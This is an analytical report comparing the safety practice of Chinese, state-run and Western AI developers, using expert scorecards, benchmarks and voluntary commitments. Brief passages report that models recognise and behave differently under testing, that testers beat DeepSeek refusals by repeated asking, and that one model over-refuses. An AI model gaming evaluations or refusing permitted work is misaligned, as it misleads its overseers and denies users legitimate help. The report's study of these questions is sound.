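# How the safety practice of Chinese, state-run and Western private AI developers compares

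## The developers being compared and what counts as careful practice

The safety practice of an AI developer is the work it does to learn whether its models could cause serious harm and to prevent that harm. This work varies greatly between companies and between countries. Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the most capable general-purpose models, known as the frontier, come largely from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Private money funds nearly all frontier work. If that money ran out, the work might slow down everywhere, or it might pass to Chinese firms, government-owned or government-funded laboratories, or companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

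A collapse in investment could make AI safer by slowing its development. But if the lead then passed to developers who test and restrict their models less, the slowdown would improve safety less than it seems to. People who worry about such a handover often start from the premise that the successors would be less careful than the companies they replaced.

### Who might take over after a bust

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes the usual scenario, in which American companies run short of cash, cut staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese developers, funded by a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital, then use cheap open models to win the customers those companies abandon. The Week's *The asymmetric fallout* (2026) explains that the Chinese funding might last because state banks do not face investors demanding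 their capital back. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that China has placed narrower bets on manufacturing and consumer uses, partly to avoid a bubble.

This argument has weaknesses. Chatham House treats the bust as a hypothetical. It sees two pressures behind the talk of a bubble, and one of them, a plateau in what models can do, did not appear in 2026, although a bust requires only that revenue fall short of spending. Winning customers with cheap models is also different from building the most capable ones, and The Week itself names computing power as China's weak point. Google, which has a large business outside AI, might well outlast rivals that depend on investors' money.

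Anthropic, which has a stake in the comparison, makes the bluntest claim that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), which calls for tighter controls on chip sales to China, grants that more researchers in Chinese laboratories now worry about safety, but denies that their worry has produced practices on a par with American ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, reports only "some evidence" that Chinese developers may be less focused on AI safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead produces safer outcomes. Even if such a lead made no one safer, Chinese developers could still be less careful today. In *The AI arms race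 has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, so evidence from a year or two ago may describe firms that have since changed.

### Three groups that overlap

Chinese developers, meaning firms based in mainland China, are mostly private, and their origins are unusual by American standards. Gul reports that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong model in June 2026. Their ownership and funding also vary. When Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four developers in late 2025, Alibaba was publicly traded. DeepSeek relied on its parent hedge fund for money and had little or no direct state support in its early success. Alibaba and Tencent had funded both Moonshot, which makes the Kimi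 models, and Z.ai, which also had money from state entities.

China's private developers are not independent of the state, though. Rules on content and model registration affect any model that a firm wants to offer legally in China, and the press has reported that some DeepSeek executives have faced travel restrictions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. Since it has not, he concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. State influence could make safety practice either more or less careful. For example, a government that can make a chatbot censor political content could also require tests for weapons knowledge.

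A state-run developer is a laboratory or company that a government owns, founded or mainly funds. China has some, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Those outside China that train language models include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Sberbank in Russia and the Swiss public universities behind the Apertus model. None of these developers has a model in the top ten. The distinction between state-run developers and Chinese private firms is blurry. Z.ai, for example, has state shareholders but is not state-run in this sense, though it would be if the state's stake were large enough.

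Western private developers are no more uniform. The leading three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), are the top group on the main external scorecard of company safety. The Western followers, chiefly Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, are behind them, and some show outsiders little safety work. If a bust brought down Anthropic and OpenAI, safety standards might drop even if Meta or xAI took the lead, rather than a Chinese firm or government laboratory.

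Within each of the three groups, developers differ on whether to publish their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers a question. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights. Meta, Mistral and Amazon do so for some models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Alibaba withheld the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series in 2026, then resumed publishing with Qwen 3.8.

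祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports scores as of early December 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, built for comparisons over time, and estimates that Kimi is about three months behind the frontier and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind.

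### Four questions about care

"Careful" is a loose word, and people who compare developers often mean different things by it. Four questions pin it down:

1. Does the developer find out what its model can do?
2. Does it limit the harm the model could cause?
3. Do any rules bind it that it cannot drop at will?
4. Does it tell outsiders what it did and what it found?

A developer can do well on one measure of careful practice and badly on another. It might test thoroughly but publish nothing, or publish a detailed policy but rewrite it as soon as a rival gets ahead.

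To find out what a model can do, a developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act beyond human control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, runs tests of this kind for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could manage to ones that require ten or more years of experience. In a longer exercise, the model must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines through a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers record how many tasks the model solves and how far it gets in the attack.

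Passing such a test does not prove that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by over 100 experts, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. It also warns that testers who find no danger have not shown that the danger is low, especially if they had little time or limited access to the model.

Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, they filter questions and answers, monitor for suspicious use, ban accounts, and release to a small trusted group first. Each of these sometimes fails, so developers combine them, hoping that a filter will catch a request the model should have refused. Protecting the weights from theft is also a safeguard, because a thief could remove a stolen model's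 protections.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Its core elements are what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the developer will add stronger security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring. Some commitments go further. The version of OpenAI's framework in force at the end of 2025 had a "critical" tier at which the company would halt development until it had put specified safeguards in place. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Developers outside the West have written them too, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi.

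A safety framework alone is weak evidence that rules bind a developer, because the developer can rewrite it. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, create legal duties that a company cannot escape by editing its policy.

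Developers usually inform outsiders through a system card (or model card), a document released with a new model that gives its test results and known limits. Reporting incidents and giving independent testers access before release also count as disclosure.

### What publishing the weights takes away

Most safeguards assume that the developer controls who uses the model and how. Publication ends that control, and it does so for good.

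| Safeguard | While the developer keeps the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Hold against most users, though skilled attackers find ways round them | Remain at first, but anyone with the weights can train them away |
| Filters on questions and answers | Cover every user | Work only where the person running the model chooses to add them |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer spot misuse | Cannot reach private copies |
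| Account bans | Cut off the offender | Have no effect on someone who holds a copy |
| Repairs | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access to the model | Leaves existing copies in circulation |

Refusals are the main safeguard that remains once a model's weights are released, but they are weak. AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In its own cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

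A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still take care, but it has to do so before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. The developer can also test the model after modifying it as an attacker would. Before its 2025 open-weight release, OpenAI deliberately trained versions of the model for harm and reported that they fell short of its "high" danger threshold. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. This risk can be small for each release but large across many releases.

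Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is part of safety practice, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model has done badly at limiting harm, however well it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. But a test that compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones measures a difference in release policy along with any difference in care, and only a comparison of open models with open models can separate the two. Publishing weights also helps with disclosure, because anyone with enough computing power can examine the model without asking permission. Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow this for their best models. Even so, the weights reveal nothing about what the developer tested before release.

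### One Chinese word for safety and security

Some terms in Chinese documents are hard to translate. According to Webster, Mandarin generally uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to be secure and controllable and for better measures to guard against loss of control. In English-language writing on AI safety, loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Webster, following Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks "control" has a broader meaning in the speech, though he expects that Xi would want to avoid such disasters too.

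When a Chinese company reports an *anquan* test, it may have checked whether its chatbot gives politically forbidden answers. This is part of content security, the regulators' effort to keep illegal or banned material out of training data and output. The company may instead have checked whether hackers can break into the service, or whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Only the last of these is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Always translating *anquan* as "safety" gives some firms too much credit, while reading it as censorship overlooks real work on catastrophic risk. Avoiding both errors requires finding out what each test checked.

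### Evidence of practice and evidence of disclosure

No one kind of evidence answers all four questions. Expert scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish. Pledges and frameworks record what a developer has promised, while laws and technical standards set out what it must do. Government tests, and research programmes that put Chinese and Western models through the same trials, can show how well refusals hold, but they reveal little about what the developer knew before release. Release decisions, staffing and incidents are the closest evidence of actual conduct. The evidence on state-run developers is mostly individual cases. There is no record of how a developer that is now behind would behave in the lead, so that question can only be argued. According to the index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and American developers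 still led at the end of 2026.

Anthropic supports its case by citing figures that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures measure disclosure, so they don't show how much testing took place. The count would be the same whether the other ten laboratories had tested nothing, kept their results private, or given them to a regulator.

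A company that has done good safety work usually has reasons to mention it, so silence from ten of the thirteen laboratories still makes it less likely that thorough testing is common among them. But those reasons vary with the laws a company is subject to and the customers it wants to win, so this inference is weaker when comparing developers in different countries than within one country. Where an outside body has tested the model itself, its result is better evidence of how well the safeguards work than a published policy or the lack of one.

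## Expert scorecards of company safety

The main external scorecard of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. The summer 2026 edition grades the three leading companies, the Western followers Meta, xAI and Mistral, and three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai). It includes no state-run developers.

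### How the institute produces its grades

Staff at the institute collect evidence on 37 indicators. Each is a narrow question about a company, such as whether it pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators): whether the company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test it before release.
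- Current harms (nine): results on safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards, watermarks, user privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four): how well the company's published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk.
- Existential safety (four): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
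- Information sharing (ten): what the company tells governments and the public, and which voluntary schemes it has joined.

Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish, supplemented by press reports and benchmark results. The institute also emailed every company a 35-question survey in April 2026. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades cover models that newer ones have since overtaken.

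Seven reviewers, most of them academics who work on machine learning or AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They graded against an absolute standard. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests with independent review, while an F means the company has no credible assessment. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. Because every domain counts equally, an indicator can matter more in a domain that has few of them. If reviewers weigh indicators evenly, each of the four governance indicators affects the total two and a half times as much as each of the ten information-sharing indicators.

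### Scores by company and by group

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
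| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are for summer 2026. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

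The leading three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, average 2.32 overall. The Western followers average 0.77 and the Chinese firms 0.74, both about a grade and a half lower. On this scorecard, Chinese firms are less careful than the leading three, but so are the Western followers as a group.

Each group has only three companies, so one company can change the average a lot. Meta accounts for more than half of the Western followers' combined score. Without Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.49, about the same as DeepSeek and well below Z.ai and Alibaba. If these scores are a fair guide, a handover from the leading three to Z.ai would lower standards more than one to Meta but less than one to xAI.

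The top three companies' scores have barely changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), even though reviewers criticised all three, along with Meta, for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. The Chinese firms' average fell 0.30 points from 1.04. xAI's score fell 0.52 points, while Meta's rose 0.22.

These changes are a poor guide to what the companies did differently. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July. The company's practice is unlikely to have improved and collapsed that fast. Between the December and July editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain. Reviewers also seem to have marked risk assessment more harshly, since grades in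 that domain fell from a D or D+ to an F for all three Chinese firms and from a B to a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking within one edition is more reliable than changes in a company's score across editions.

### Why the Chinese firms do better on current harms

Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta (D-), xAI (F) and Mistral (F). Both Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, below Meta (D+) and xAI (D-). Differences in the evidence used for the two domains explain much of this reversal.

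Benchmarks make up a large part of the evidence on current harms. These are fixed sets of questions or tasks that outside researchers give to each company's model, so the results don't depend on how much the company chooses to publish. The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's Muse Spark. Averaging its figures for the other eight companies gives this comparison:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Leading three | Chinese firms | xAI and Mistral |
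|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is safer) | Resisting attempts to extract violent, fraudulent or discriminatory answers | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | Refusing requests that break regulations or company policies | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| TrustLLM (higher is safer) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Center for AI Safety collection (lower is safer) | Among other things, resisting hijacking, refusing hazardous virology questions and not lying under pressure | 44.9 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

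On the first three benchmarks, the Chinese firms are close to the leading three and ahead of xAI and Mistral. Alibaba had the best HELM Safety score of any company (0.98), and Z.ai had the best AIR-Bench score (0.94). Z.ai's result may partly reflect excessive caution, because AIR-Bench counts refusals and a model that refuses too readily scores well. Z.ai had the lowest score of the eight (0.46) on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chinese rules on what chatbots must refuse probably also help.

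The Center for AI Safety's collection tests for something closer to serious misuse, and the Chinese firms do clearly worse on it than Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's average of 57.7 is no better than theirs. On the hazardous virology questions, where 100 is the worst possible score, DeepSeek scored 100, Alibaba and Google 99.5, and Z.ai 98.4, while Anthropic scored 42.3 and xAI 43.9. Alibaba's average for the whole collection is probably too favorable, because it has no result for the test of attempts to hijack an AI agent. Z.ai scored 75.8 on that test and DeepSeek 90.9. If Alibaba had matched Z.ai's score, its average would have worsened from 56.3 to about 60.

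Reviewers also marked companies down for known incidents, such as the sexualised images that xAI's Grok produced and a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading consumers and endangering children. This favours companies whose failures seldom reach a court or the newspapers the reviewers read. The institute's entries for the Chinese firms are short, which may mean that these firms caused less harm or that less of it came to light. If less of it came to light, a grade of C- is too high.

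For risk assessment, the grading sheets list what each company disclosed about five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. The institute found no disclosures on any of these for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. It reported GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, as evidence of the model's abilities rather than as part of a risk assessment.

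Meta, by contrast, published a long report on Muse Spark. Meta concluded that the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI published less, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, but it released some results for biology, cyberattacks and deception.

The three leading companies also have gaps in risk assessment. None ran a human uplift trial on the model that reviewers graded. Such a trial measures whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. No company commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A company with a C+ in risk assessment therefore looks for dangerous capabilities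 and reports what it finds, but mostly checks its own work.

The F matters more to the premise than the C-. Refusing everyday harmful requests is a useful safeguard that benefits users now. But if a Chinese firm took the lead, its models would be the first to reach new levels of skill in biology or hacking, and a company that does not look for those skills would have no particular reason to hold such a model back.

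### Whistleblowing

Three of the institute's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, because staff are often the only people who know whether a company skipped a test or misreported a result. These indicators cover whether the company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed some details or related arrangements. The better policies offer several ways to report, some anonymous, and cover breaches of the company's safety framework and misleading statements to regulators. They are much weaker on what happens after someone makes a report, and even the best companies score at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints.

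No Chinese firm has published a whistleblowing policy, and neither have xAI or Mistral. This is one of the clearer differences between them and the three leading companies, but a good policy does not guarantee that employees who speak up are treated well. Reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, an allegedly retaliatory firing at OpenAI, and retaliation at Alibaba against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

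Reviewers disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave the companies credit for the absence of reports. The second view is generous, because few complaints reach the public where there is no channel for making them. A company where nobody dares to speak would probably have the same clean record as one that treats whistleblowers well.

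### Silence and neglect look alike

The institute acknowledges that the same difficulty affects most of the index. It also cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and it does not grade how well they protect model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

The survey was supposed to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01. Answering is one of the information-sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit there and leaves reviewers with less evidence for other indicators.

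The scores of Meta and xAI show how hard it is to separate safety practice from disclosure. In winter 2025 xAI answered the survey and Meta did not. By summer 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, and their scores moved in opposite directions. Apart from the survey, Meta had published its report on Muse Spark, and Grok's images had caused a scandal. The index cannot show how much each of these changes affected the scores.

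Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model. In this case, evidence of outside testing was missing because none had been done. That makes it a little more likely that other firms that say nothing about outside testing have also neglected it, though this is only one answer from one company.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral instead objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That objection would also apply to DeepSeek and Z.ai. One indicator does count against open-weight developers, because it measures whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards. But another counts in their favour, because the institute treats weights that customers can run privately as good for privacy. Most of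 Mistral's low grades have little to do with its release policy, since a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its best models, and its overall score is more than twice Mistral's.

The choice of reviewers could also skew the results. Axios notes that several are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. They may overrate companies that talk about extinction and underrate those that dismiss it, as Mistral does. But leaving out the existential-safety domain would not bring the Chinese firms any closer to the leading three, because those three received their own lowest grades there.

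The index's choice of companies is a more serious limitation. The institute chose them in April 2026, mainly for their models' strength on Arena, a public leaderboard, and their continuing investment in frontier work. It kept DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. Moonshot, which now has the strongest Chinese model, is absent, as are ByteDance and MiniMax. The average of 0.74 covers only three Chinese companies, and the others could be better or worse.

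### Allowing for differences in the law

American companies tend to describe their safety work in voluntary public commitments. Chinese companies answer more to regulators, and may follow a draft rule or an official standard without announcing their own policy. A panel that looked only for American-style documents would miss some of the Chinese companies' safety work.

The institute tries to correct for this. For each domain, it gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, including binding laws, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much force each kind has in practice. Reviewers also get summaries of the European Union's code of practice and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. However, reviewers get no rule for how much credit a legal duty should earn, so each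 decides alone.

Some of the bias remains because several information-sharing indicators depend on whether a company has joined a particular scheme, including the G7's reporting process, the European code and the institute's own survey. China is not in the G7, and a Chinese firm that sells mainly at home gains little from joining such schemes.

Chinese law helps these companies' grades in other areas. For example, China requires labels on AI-generated content, so the institute credits all three Chinese firms with marking AI-written text, while it found no such marking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. In its advice to each Chinese firm, the institute writes that the firm's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership. One criticism is that leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". Without the credit for regulation,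 the Chinese average would be lower and the small gap with the Western followers would be wider, but the institute does not publish scores calculated that way.

Whether to remove the credit for legally required safeguards depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone using a model today, a safeguard required by law is as good as one the company chose, and the company cannot drop it at will. For someone asking how these firms would behave at the frontier, it matters that no binding national rule in China yet deals explicitly with frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, according to the institute's summary. The Chinese firms' grades fit this pattern. They are passable in areas covered by legal requirements but failing in risk assessment, for which the law sets few requirements.

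### Two narrower rankings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, grades only the companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

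None of the twelve companies is Chinese. The Chinese firms Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the three had done so, and neither had Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. SaferAI left all these companies out of its table instead of giving them zero, so xAI's 16% looks closer to the bottom of the industry than it is.

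The two scorecards mostly agree where they overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both, and Meta is ahead of xAI. They differ on Google DeepMind, which is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index but one point behind Meta in the other scorecard. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The index also considers research and test results, where Google DeepMind is stronger. The agreement between the scorecards counts for less because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the index's safety-frameworks domain.

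SaferAI also checks only whether a document describes a process, not whether the process is good or the company follows it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. G42's third place warrants particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Stanford University researchers measure openness instead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. It includes Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, but not Z.ai. Only some of the indicators concern safety, and others cover topics such as energy use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among ten companies that disclose no key information about their environmental impact.

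Stanford University (2025) ranked Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI in the bottom half. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 out of 100 and Meta's from 60 to 31, leaving both below the average of 40. Stanford had made the criteria stricter, so part of these declines may not reflect changes at the companies. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all scored poorly even though they have published model weights.

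Stanford's ranking therefore supports the AI Safety Index's main finding that the Chinese firms and the Western followers both score poorly, with no clear national divide. But it probably shares the Index's weakness. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Stanford's team had to prepare the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The same four companies later ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey. Stanford's team also prepared Anthropic's report, so a company that does not file its own may still do a lot of safety work. The models Stanford scored, such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now several generations old.

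None of the three rankings scores Moonshot, ByteDance or MiniMax. Their only relevant finding on state-run developers comes from SaferAI, which reports that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made the same promise in Seoul as Z.ai and also failed to publish a framework.

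## Voluntary pledges and published safety frameworks

The promise that Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute did not keep was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that most makers of powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical.

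The two texts differ on what a company does when its model turns out to be dangerous. Seoul signatories promise to say in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and to stop if they cannot stay below that level. The Chinese text includes neither promise. Since 2024, however, several Western signatories have loosened their promises to stop.

### Who signed in China

The Chinese commitments come from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the commitments. The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists as signatories DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Two other signatories belong to the state-owned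 phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. The remaining six are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, Ant Group and the security company 360.

Moonshot, now the Chinese developer closest to the lead, did not sign. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, but none competes at the frontier. Honor and Vivo make phones, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity, and ZTE makes telecoms equipment. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) ("Blue book on AI safety governance") still reported 22 signatories in January 2026, so Moonshot had not joined by then. It is not a signatory of the Seoul text either.

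The Chinese commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for violations, but ministry backing gives them added weight. Singer notes that an earlier industry pledge, which AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020, became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores the current commitments might therefore be ignoring an early version of future regulation.

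### The two texts clause by clause

The Chinese text has six clauses and the Seoul text has eight, plus a list of general good practices. They cover many of the same subjects:

| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader and a specialist team for AI safety | Assigned roles and enough resources to carry out the pledge |
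| Testing | Red-teaming (staged attacks on the model) before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Assessment of severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; red-teaming by insiders and outsiders |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company sets | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
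| Reaching a limit | Processes for finding and reducing risks | No further development or deployment unless the remaining risk stays below the threshold |
| Data | Detection of poisoned training data, encryption and access controls | No clause |
| Computer systems | Monitoring, regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents | Protection of unreleased weights from hackers and insiders |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures | No clause |
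| Transparency | Public information on safety measures and on a model's abilities, limits and risks | A published safety framework, public reports on how the company applies it, and more detail for governments |
| Research | Risks of agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" | Societal risks of frontier AI |

The Chinese commitments go further in some areas, such as the security of training data and of the systems that run a model. They also mention open-source releases, which matter more for Chinese companies than for most Seoul signatories, although the word "appropriate" lets each company decide what to do. Someone worried about leaks of customer data would probably prefer the Chinese text.

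The Chinese testing clause is weak on catastrophic misuse. It requires red-teaming, but the tests it singles out check whether a model is safe and reliable in ordinary commercial and professional work. A company could check that its model gives sound medical and legal advice, attack it with a few hundred forbidden prompts, and honestly report that it had met the clause without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. The Seoul text leaves less room for this because it specifies red-teaming against "severe and novel threats" and defines the whole exercise in terms of severe risks.

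### Baselines and thresholds

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines a threshold as the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Companies can set the threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, but it must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. They also have to monitor how close each model is to the threshold. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

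The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds and to stop when a model fails to meet them. A company could use the Chinese text's "risk baseline" in the same way, but the Chinese phrase means only a baseline that suits actual needs. The clause doesn't tie that baseline to severe harm or require a company to stop when a model falls short.

Singer suggests an economic reason for the difference. Beijing wants AI to raise growth, and after its earlier crackdown on technology companies it did not want to appear to be overregulating again. Red lines could have given that impression. If he is right, the omission reflects government priorities more than the companies' attitudes, and officials could reverse it.

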